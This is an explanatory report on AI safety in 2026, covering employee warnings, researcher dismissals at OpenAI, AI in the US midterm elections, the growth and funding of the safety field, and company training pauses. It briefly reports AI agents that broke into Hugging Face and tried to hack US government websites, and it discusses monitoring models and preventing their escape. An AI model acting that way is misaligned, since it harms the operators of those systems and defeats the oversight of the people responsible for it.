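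A better test is whether a marketing department would want the warnings. Hubinger told the public that his own company, Anthropic, had no plan for controlling the technology it was trying to build, just before it asked investors for money. That could frighten away customers and encourage strict regulation. But he also praised Anthropic's effort, and the company's reputation for caution helps it recruit. The July letter is easier to explain as good publicity, because the companies endorsed it and it required nothing of them.

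Anthropic's formal warning to investors is weaker evidence of sincerity than it seems. Reuters reported that the company planned to mention "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the documents for its share sale. Companies have to disclose serious risks to investors, and their lawyers tend to list everything that could go wrong because this protects the company if someone sues.

Employees' warnings can also be sincere and still help their employer's marketing. A company might tolerate or welcome frightening posts because they make its models sound important. There is fairly strong evidence that most of these employees meant what they said, but much weaker evidence on whether their companies benefited.

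Others doubt the warnings because so many of the people giving them have kept their jobs. They argue that anyone who believed the work had a 10% chance of killing everyone would stop doing it. The usual answer is that less responsible competitors would build the technology anyway, which is how Marks explained the companies' behaviour. A safety researcher can also reasonably think that the risk would be higher if they left. Coxon rejected the argument about competitors and urged researchers to ask themselves whether to keep their heads down "because 'it's happening anyway'". Irving thinks the companies exaggerate how much they depend on each other and could slow down on their own.

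### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who had allegedly shared confidential material with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said they had broken its rules for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026).

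The three replied on 8 October in a public letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, including the committee that Christiano had just joined. They denied mishandling information and urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) quotes their concern that the company's messages about the case had left former colleagues "afraid to speak".

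Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems' behaviour possible to monitor. According to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

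OpenAI answered the next day that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and which rule it broke. Both could be partly true, because someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work. AI companies also have good reasons to protect some information, such as details that would help an attacker steal a model.

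The case differs from the warnings in September because OpenAI's stated complaint was about confidential information, not opinions posted in public. Staff might still become more cautious about both. If Korbak's account is correct, an employee whose job includes talking to an outside investigator can't easily tell which conversations might lead to dismissal. In the threshold model, that uncertainty would make people wait for more colleagues to speak first, and even a small increase in caution could keep many staff silent.

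Staff who feel ignored inside a company have more reason to go public. Rosie Campbell, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, told Reuters that before she left, its teams had become more isolated from each other and it was harder to influence the technology's direction. Other staff in the Palisade videos complained that AI companies celebrated people who built new models more than those who urged caution. If the dismissals discourage employees from talking to outside evaluators as well, public resignation may become one of the few ways to raise an alarm.

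## How did concern about AI enter elections and law?

On 3 November 2026, American voters gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress and sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballots. Strong federal AI law is now much more likely than before the election. But very few people chose a candidate mainly because of AI, and candidates who raised it usually talked about data centres, jobs and billionaires rather than extinction.

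### From Bletchley to Paris

Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China and 26 other countries agreed in a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States each announced an institute to test such models, and President Joe Biden ordered developers to share the results of their safety tests with the government.

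By the Paris summit in February 2025, many governments were more interested in competing. US Vice President JD Vance told delegates that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and neither the United States nor Britain signed the closing declaration. Donald Trump had already revoked Biden's order. By the middle of that year, the race with China was Congress's main concern about AI, according to the R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025*.

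American public opinion doesn't explain this change, because politicians lost interest in safety while Pew's measure of public concern stayed almost level.

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024, but the European Commission could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

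### Laws in the American states

With no federal AI law, several states passed their own. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements. Illinois passed the country's first law requiring yearly independent safety audits of frontier AI companies, according to Trahan's *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026).

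Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, also describes how Congress nearly blocked such laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The White House tried and failed to add the ban to a defence bill, then ordered the Justice Department to act against states that had passed AI protections.

Five weeks before the 2026 U.S. midterm election, the White House and technology executives agreed on an accord that relied on company-run safeguards, outside audits and oversight by company boards. The accord rested on corporate promises and created no regulator (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*), so voters who wanted binding federal rules still had none.

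### Who paid for the campaigns

A super PAC is an American political committee that may spend without limit on elections but may not give money to candidates. AI-focused super PACs spent $72.3 million on the 2026 elections, according to Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*. Most of it came from these groups:

| Group | Main donors | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna ($25 million) | Light regulation and one national standard that overrides state laws |
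| Public First | Anthropic ($40 million to an affiliated nonprofit); Anthropic's chief executive and some of its researchers | Stronger safeguards |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI industry employees, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Making AI industry money a political liability |

Groups that favoured regulation outspent their opponents, by $44.4 million to $27.9 million. Much of the money on both sides came from people who were building frontier AI. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) uses another count, which totals $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The two counts probably include slightly different groups.

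The super PAC Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million and looked likely to dominate the election. But it reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026 (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*), and it finished with more than $20 million unspent. The Intercept found that the network had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

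The biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher. The result is poor evidence that voters rejected AI regulation, because Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan (2026) points out in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Bores thought the spending had at least "served to elevate the issue of AI".

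### What the money won and lost

Leading the Future and Public First both supported candidates from each party. These are the general-election results that Gage lists, leaving out the safe seats where Leading the Future spent much of its money:

| Network | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 1 won, 0 lost | 0 won, 3 lost |
| Public First | 4 won, 0 lost | 1 won, 4 lost |

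All five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost, so a candidate's party was a much better predictor of the result than which network had paid for the adverts. If support from a safety group had won many votes, Public First's Republicans should have done better than Leading the Future's, but they mostly lost too.

The two networks backed opposing candidates in one Florida district. Public First spent about $857,000 on the Republican, Scott Singer, and Leading the Future spent about $260,000 on the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz. Moskowitz won by 5 points. Judged only by the networks' positions on regulation, the result would look like a victory for the industry.

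Voters also had little chance to reward or punish either network's views, because both networks' adverts mostly avoided AI, according to *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026). South Carolina was an exception. Leading the Future's committees spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham, and her challenger, Annie Andrews, raised the subject by calling her "Data Center Darline". Andrews won by 4.4 points. The money may have hurt Graham by giving Andrews something to attack.

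Win rates can also overstate a network's influence, because a network that supports candidates in safe seats will win nearly every time without changing anything. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that AI and cryptocurrency super PACs won every race that their candidates were going to win anyway, while most of their money in competitive races went to losers.

Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together made AI an issue in their adverts, and all ten candidates they targeted in the general election lost. Nine were Republicans, including the Ohio senator Jon Husted, whom both groups targeted. Democrats gained at least seven Senate seats and more than 40 House seats that day, and Gage warns that the effect of the groups' spending is hard to separate from the national swing to Democrats.

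A perfect record is also less surprising than it looks. If each of Tomorrow Together's six targets had an 80% chance of losing anyway, and the races were independent, all six would lose about 26% of the time. In a wave year this would happen more often, because the same national mood affects every race. The tenth target, Jimmy Gomez of California, was a Democrat, so the wave can't explain his defeat, but many local factors could.

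### The data-centre ballots

The local ballots are better evidence of what voters thought, because people voted directly on data centres, without party labels. The measures appeared in ten states, with almost 20 of them in Ohio, and the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a report on some of the measures. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter, and Perry, Ohio, put conditions on large operators seeking tax breaks.

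A measure usually reaches the ballot where residents have already organised against a project, so 40 out of 41 overstates how one-sided opinion is elsewhere. Still, polls suggest that opposition is common across the country. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) cites a Gallup survey from May in which seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community.

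Some of the elections for governor may matter more to the industry. Democrats who had taken a hard line on data centres won in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, states that Republicans had long controlled (PBS News, *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead*, 2026). Gina Hinojosa, who won in Texas, wants to halt construction until the state passes a law on data centres' effects on water, electricity, air and property rights. Texas accounts for 41% of the new American data-centre capacity expected in 2028, according to *What we just witnessed was an AI earthquake* (Curi, 2026). Nearly two-thirds of the country's planned capacity for that year could face delays, though most analysts did not expect Democrats to block it permanently.

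Delays on that scale could slow AI development, which many safety advocates want. But voters worried about their electricity bills may be satisfied if data centres pay for their own power, and that would not make AI models any safer.

### How much did AI affect votes for Congress?

An exit poll found that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Supporters of regulation have often quoted this figure, but it doesn't mean that AI decided more than half of the votes, because people could call several issues crucial or major. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that larger shares of voters said the same of government corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran.

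Questions that made voters choose a single issue gave very different results:

| Poll | Question | Share for AI or data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Exit poll, November | A crucial or major factor in the vote | 56% |
| NBC News, October | Most important issue facing the country | 3% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | Most important problem facing the country | 3% |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove the vote | 1% |
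| *New York Times*/Siena, October | Most important issue, in the voter's own words | Under 0.5% |

The Cygnal figure comes from *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026), and the Reuters and *New York Times* figures come from *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). In the *New York Times* poll, 22% named the economy.

Even a small group of voters can decide a close race. Brad Carson, who leads Public First, argues that politics is about "stitching together intense voters". If 1% of all voters switched from the Republican to the Democrat because of AI, the margin would shift by 2 points. That would not have changed the result in any of the three contests that Leading the Future's Republicans lost, where the margins ranged from 3.3 to 5.8 points. AI could have had a larger effect on people who put another issue first, but these polls can't measure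 it.

The exit poll also gives direct evidence that many people did not base their vote on data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters who opposed having one nearby backed Democrats. But most Republicans also opposed having one nearby, and still voted overwhelmingly for their own party.

Measuring the effect of AI properly would require comparing candidates who took different positions on it but ran in otherwise similar races. Two early comparisons did not do this. In one, Newsweek found that 13 of 15 defeated House Republicans had records in favour of speeding up AI. That would be informative if far fewer of the Republicans who kept their seats had such records, but without that comparison, that share could simply reflect what most Republicans believed. Newsweek also made its count the morning after the vote, before all the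 results were in.

In the other comparison, however, Democrats who featured data centres in their adverts tended to do worse than those who did not, according to an analysis cited in Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). The magazine suggests that the issue no longer set Democrats apart, because Republicans had also turned against data centres. Campaigns may also have used these adverts most in difficult districts, where Democrats would have won more narrowly anyway.

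Campaign professionals disagreed about whether the subject could sway voters. Some evidently thought it could. The committee that helps elect House Democrats mentioned AI or data centres in its public advice for almost half of the key races, and technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democratic advertising. But before the election, strategists from both parties told the *New York Post* that attacks on data centres were performing poorly.

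### How each side explained the result

Carson told Axios that the country had witnessed "an AI earthquake" and that voters wanted rules for AI and data centres. The Future of Life Institute's head of American policy titled his statement *The pro-human movement is winning* (Kleinman, 2026). Hiscott and Hendrycks, who write for the Center for AI Safety, were more careful and thought it unclear how strongly AI had affected the congressional elections.

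Before the vote, industry-backed groups had argued that people didn't dislike AI enough to change their votes, and the single-issue polls support this. They had also argued that safety groups were preparing to take credit for victories they had not caused, which the Democratic wave supports. Neither claim accounts for the results of the local ballots. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future said it was committed to several election cycles and would be back in 2028.

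*Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (Gardner, 2026), published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, separates AI's role in the campaign, its place on the ballot and in voters' decisions, and the effect of the results on policy. These distinctions are sensible because the effects differ so much in size. AI clearly affected local ballots and probably had a small effect on who won seats in Congress, but those seats could make a large difference to AI law.

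### Extinction, electricity and corporate power

None of the 41 local measures was about superintelligence or extinction. The exit poll combined "AI and data centers" in one answer, so its 56% includes people worried about their water supply as well as those who feared for humanity.

Most of the other evidence points to everyday concerns. Reason reports that voters worried most that data centres would raise electricity prices, which links the issue to the cost of living, the top concern in the NBC poll. House Democrats' advice to campaigns focused on Republicans who had "backed a bill to give data center developers" $80 billion in tax breaks. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic adviser who worked on several campaigns, told Newsweek that voters felt the world was changing faster and that they had less control over it, rather than being angry about any one thing AI was doing.

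Corporate power came up often. Sherrod Brown, who defeated Husted in Ohio, had called him "the face of data centers" (Newton, 2026, *The AI backlash needs a plan*). In his victory speech, Brown said, "I do not work for data centers". *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech* (Hendrix, 2026) includes this and several similar remarks. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies alongside health insurers and drug companies. But hostility to rich technology executives had limits. A Californian proposal for a 5% tax on billionaires' wealth appeared to be heading for defeat the morning after the election, following well-funded opposition from technology leaders and some prominent Democrats.

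Extinction came up in the campaign, but rarely. One advert in Montana showed Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, who won re-election easily, used his victory speech to attack technology leaders for building bunkers while they warned that their own products risked human extinction. Abdul El-Sayed won a Senate seat in Michigan after calling for a ban on superintelligence. He had also tied AI to jobs and the cost of living, so his win can't show how many people voted for him because of the ban.

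Many voters told pollsters that they cared about extinction, and a candidate who mentions both jobs and extinction may appeal to people worried about either. But the election provides almost no evidence that fear of extinction changed votes, and members of Congress who believe they won because of electricity prices will probably deal with prices first.

### What the new Congress may do

In September, before the election, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the most far-reaching proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November, the magazine Reason argued that the bill would make some existing AI illegal. That month, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement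 a priority for the next Congress.

A stronger version of an existing bill has a better chance. Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in the summer of 2026, with safety and transparency requirements for the most capable models. Trahan is now revising it to place independent evaluators inside the largest AI companies and make developers report near misses as well as serious incidents. Her version would also let the government order a company to pause a model if the company had not done enough to prevent a catastrophe.

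In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) expects Congress to pass a law stronger than the original FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027, with compulsory testing and government approval for the most powerful models. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so the law would still need Republican votes, four of them if Democrats hold 56 seats, as Hashim thinks they might.

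In Newsweek's ratings of lawmakers, the average Republican and Democrat were close together on safety, regulation, jobs and national security, and far apart only on data centres. Some Republicans have defied the White House on AI. Doug Fiefia, for example, won a race for the Utah state Senate in June after the administration had pressed him to drop a bill on AI transparency (Axios, *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026).

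Democrats may also disagree among themselves about what to pass. Some want to start with disclosure rules that California and New York already have, while others want a halt to data-centre construction or new taxes to protect workers. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, quote a party insider as saying, "There is no plan." They expect bans on superintelligence and laws making developers pay for harm to get serious consideration for the first time. Investigations are more certain than new laws, because a House majority can hold hearings without the Senate or the president. Casar has said that Democrats will call AI company chiefs to testify.

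Any new law would also need Trump's signature. Hashim thinks the scale of the defeat could persuade him to sign something he would have rejected a year earlier, but his administration spent 2025 trying to stop the states from regulating AI. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. With 56 senators and 261 representatives, the most Hashim thinks likely, Democrats would need another 11 votes in the Senate and 29 in the House.

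## How has the safety field grown, and what can it now do?

The number of people working full-time on AI safety grew from about 400 in 2022 to about 1,100 by 2025. The field also publishes far more research, and several governments have opened institutes to test AI models. But the field is still tiny compared with the AI industry, and the cost of training the largest models has grown much faster than the number of safety staff. Wider support has made it easier to recruit senior engineers, get outside testers into AI companies and persuade those companies to slow down, though the slowdowns so far have been short.

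### People

These are rough estimates of the number of people working full-time on AI safety:

| Type of work | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 300 | 600 |
| Governance, policy and advocacy | 100 | 500 |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 |

The 2025 figures appear in *Safety Research & Resources*, a page on an AI safety wiki. They are based on a list of 68 technical organisations and 45 others, with an estimate of how many staff at each work on safety. The technical workforce has grown by about 21% a year over the long run, which implies that it had about 240 people in 2020.

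The estimated fivefold rise in governance staff is probably too high. Organisations founded before 2022 had about 250 governance staff in 2025, yet the 2022 estimate for all organisations was only 100. Some of these organisations grew, but the 2022 estimate probably missed others.

The 2025 figures are too low for some organisations and too high for others. They include ten people at a Berkeley research centre, where a staff member thought the true number was about 18, and 25 at a Cambridge centre, where perhaps a quarter of the work concerns the most advanced AI. The largest omission is people who work on safety at universities or companies but don't belong to a safety organisation. The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours includes more of them and estimates that "several thousand people" work on major AI risks.

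Part of the growth has come from government bodies that did not exist in 2022. In 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute had about 75 people working on safety, the European AI Office about 50, and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation about 10.

### Research papers

Safety research has also become a larger part of AI research as a whole. These figures cover papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences:

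| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3,669 | 26 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 4,998 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 11,979 | 999 | 8.3% |

A language model classified the papers from their titles and abstracts, so the boundary between safety and neighbouring subjects such as reliability is fuzzy, but the trend is much too strong for that fuzzy boundary to explain it.

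Safety's share of accepted papers rose more than eightfold between 2020 and 2025, but the gap between the number of safety papers and the number of other papers roughly tripled. The conferences accepted 718 more safety papers in 2025 than in 2020, and 7,862 more papers on other subjects. Those subjects include fairness, for example, so not all of the other papers make AI more capable.

Most of the growth came from researchers outside the dedicated safety organisations. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers were linked to one of these organisations or to a safety funder. In 2026, about 150 of 954 were. The headcount of 1,100 therefore leaves out many people who now publish safety research.

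### Money

Philanthropists gave AI safety $110–130 million in 2024, according to the wiki page *Field Building Analysis*. Much of the money comes from one foundation, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Researchers thanked it in 120 of the safety papers, while the next most common philanthropic funder appeared in ten.

Britain gave the task force that became its AI Security Institute an initial £100 million in 2023, about as much as all philanthropists gave the field the following year. AI companies also pay for their own safety teams, but they rarely publish the cost, so nobody can calculate a reliable total.

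Spending on AI itself is far larger than spending on AI safety. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, the cost rises nearly 14-fold in three years, while the number of safety staff grew less than threefold between 2022 and 2025. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. That is more than 600 times what philanthropists gave AI safety in 2024.

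Some of this wealth could reach the safety field. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reported in September that the next wave of philanthropic money, $40 billion a year, depended on two share listings. If a tenth of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $4 billion a year, about 30 times the 2024 total, or $3.6 million for every full-time worker in the 2025 count. The field would have to grow enormously before it could spend that much well. Its budget would also depend on the success of the companies it is supposed to scrutinise.

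### Recruiting experienced people

Training programmes are the usual way into the field. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and between 2,000 and 2,500 people should complete one in 2026. *Field Building Analysis* reports that 37% of one 2022 course's participants went on to work full-time in AI safety, and that a programme spends between $5,000 and $40,000 for each person who changes career. People who sign up for these courses already want to work on safety, so some of the 37% would have entered the field anyway.

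Until recently, most programmes were for people near the start of their careers. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) includes several new ones for people with established careers. Anthropic pays established technical leaders to do research for six weeks to six months, a fellowship called M3 does something similar for senior security professionals, and another programme helps technical people move into policy. Security experience is especially useful because a company has to protect a dangerous model from thieves and also stop the model itself from escaping.

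AI companies can also expand the field much faster by moving their own experts to safety work. In November 2026, more than 100 technical staff at Anthropic, including several leaders of its work on building more capable models, were moving from that work to alignment, security and safeguards, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. The 2025 count found 620 technical safety researchers worldwide, so one company was adding about a sixth of that number at once. Unlike most outsiders, these staff understand the newest models and have access to them, but Anthropic could also move them back.

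### Independent testing

Outside researchers can find problems that a company has missed or has not disclosed. In September 2026, the evaluator Transluce said that AI agents that appeared to come from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into a US Department of Education website. OpenAI did not confirm this but said that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Transluce was founded in 2024 and had about 15 staff a year later, so a very small organisation can add a lot to what the public knows.

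Evaluators can learn more from inside a company. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that this work has begun and that the White House's accord with technology companies recommended similar steps for the whole industry. The American government is also preparing to collect reports of AI incidents. Hashim and Irwin report that its Super Intelligence Force assigned an official to collect them at its first meeting in October, and commissioned a study of AI risks that covers control of the models.

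The media scholar David Karpf doubts that evaluators can do much without legal force behind them. Amodei had compared them to bank regulators, but Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that banks listen to regulators because the government can punish them. An evaluator who finds a company's safeguards inadequate can only tell the company or, if its contract allows, the public. Amodei's November essay partly meets this objection, because he asks Congress to let the government block the release or internal use of models that pose an unacceptable risk. Until Congress does so, evaluators work inside companies mostly by invitation.

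### Protecting whistleblowers

California's SB 53 gives AI company staff some of the protection they asked for in the 2024 "right to warn" letter. Employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks can now report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or managers who can act on it, and their company may not retaliate. The largest companies must also provide a way to report anonymously inside the company. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit founded in 2024 that had about five staff in 2025, supports people who are considering a report.

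The new protection has large gaps. It would probably have done little for Jacob Coxon, because his job was building models and he took his warning to the public. It may not help the three researchers OpenAI dismissed either, since one of them says he was dismissed for talking to METR, an evaluator that is a private organisation rather than a public authority. As outside evaluators become more important, employees will need to know what they can safely tell them.

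### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next generation of models from November to January. The company wanted more time to protect the models from theft and improve their alignment, and Amodei said it would extend the delay if it had not made enough progress by then. Anthropic also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it had better filters against misuse. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using it in research on building better ones.

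Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, used a model to estimate how much the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities, and got a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Both can be right, because Amodei was describing how far Anthropic could fall behind its competitors and Lifland was describing how much time the world would gain.

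Six weeks shrink to a few days partly because Anthropic is postponing one large training run while the rest of its research continues. Its staff can spend December improving their methods, so the run that starts in January should produce a better model than the one they would have started in November. A waiting period does more because it applies again to every new model. These are the AI Futures Project's median estimates:

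| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait (Anthropic's experiment) | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait (Amodei's proposal for a law) | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

The estimates are very uncertain, and those in the table assume that the waits continue throughout the period when AI systems speed up AI research. For the longer wait, Lifland also generously assumed that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. His group wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, so it has a reason to find Anthropic's delay inadequate. But he also says the model slightly underestimates the training delay's effect, and he calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible".

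A short delay can still be useful as practice. If companies ever have to stop in an emergency, it will help to have worked out what counts as stopping and which research may go on.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

On the day of Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. OpenAI did not propose stopping AI development, and its *People must remain in control of the future* calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

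Companies would need a common measure of capability, and OpenAI suggests perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model reads a passage of *n* words and gives the words that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *pₙ*. Then:

perplexity = (1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₙ*))^(1/*n*)

A lower perplexity is better. If the model gives every correct word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. If it gives each correct word a probability of one in two, its perplexity is 2.

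Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, takes little compute to calculate and changes smoothly as models improve, so it is convenient for setting limits. But two models can predict text equally well when only one has learned, in later training, to carry out a long task on a computer. A limit on perplexity could therefore push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, because this can add abilities without improving perplexity.

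The proposal also leaves out most of what would make it binding. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies complied or what would happen to one that didn't. OpenAI said only that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

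OpenAI argues that without shared limits, careful companies would fall behind. It had paused training twice in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the first pause came in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and that the company had also moved resources to safety by August. OpenAI says the second pause, in September, had "a real competitive cost". *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by AI company staff, describes the same risk of falling behind and adds that countries face it too.

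### Did public pressure play a part?

The timing suggests that public pressure could have contributed. Amodei first called for a slowdown in September, within a week of Coxon's resignation, while the story was receiving wide news coverage. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, report that calls from Amodei and other chief executives then drew more attention to AI risk, so the companies' own statements also caused some of the public concern. The November announcements came four weeks after an election in which Democrats had campaigned against AI companies, and Ortutay notes that pressure on the industry had been growing for months.

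The companies give other reasons. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei says he became convinced of this over several months, first of all because AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer. He said in November that no safety or security incident had caused the delay. OpenAI's September pause did follow an incident, and came hours after the company disclosed problems on government websites. Its managers may have been worried by what the agents did, how it looked, or both.

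No public evidence shows that pressure caused either company's decision, and the companies have little reason to admit it if it did. There is better evidence that slowing down has become less awkward. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run competing companies, responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the delay. A single day's share price is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that investors punished the company for waiting.

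Political support for slowing down was less certain. Donald Trump agreed in September to share information about AI dangers with China, but told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Competition also continued. The day before Anthropic announced its delay, Google DeepMind credited a leap in the performance of its Gemini models to AI that helps to improve itself.

### What more people and money can't fix

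More applicants do not help much if nobody can supervise or employ them. If the field grows by 25% a year from 1,100 people, it adds about 275 jobs in the first year, while more than 2,000 people finish fellowships in 2026. Universities, governments and AI companies hire some of the rest, and departures open up other jobs, but competition is still likely to be fierce. *Field Building Analysis* calls the focus on training researchers the field's main bottleneck. New organisations also need people who can manage a team, run an office or negotiate with a government, and a research fellowship teaches little of that.

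Funding alone also can't provide methods that nobody has discovered. Anthropic's head of alignment science has said that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. More researchers can try more ideas at once, but some experiments have to happen in order because each result determines what to try next. Lifland does not think researchers are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align such a system, even with AI helping them. Hiring more inspectors would not settle disputes about a model's risk either. Lifland warns that the science of assessing risk is still so immature that any government with the power to block a model would have to make disputed judgement calls.

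Outside researchers depend on companies for access to unreleased models, and the most serious incidents of 2026 involved models that the public could not use. Even a well-funded nonprofit can get this access only if a law requires the company to grant it or the company sees some advantage in doing so.

The hardest of these problems may be competition between countries. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, so the United States could not do it alone without falling behind. Amodei also wants to coordinate with China on safety, but he is more hopeful about what careful companies and American law can achieve. Researchers could help by developing ways for each country to check that the other is keeping an agreement, but only the two governments can make one.

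## Does growth weaken the meaning and standards of AI safety?

As the field has grown, more people have started calling their work AI safety, and they don't all mean the same thing by it. This makes it easier for companies to present ordinary improvements as safety progress. There is less evidence that newcomers have lowered the quality of research. The small community that started the field also had weaknesses, because much of its work never went through outside review.

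### How the term broadened

David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, tells the history of the term "AI safety" in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*. He thinks researchers worried about human extinction adopted it around 2015 to make their subject more respectable, because it also covered uncontroversial problems such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing. His example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), co-written by Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. The paper set out five problems that engineers could study on existing systems. One was "safe exploration", or letting a machine learn by trial and error without trying anything disastrous.

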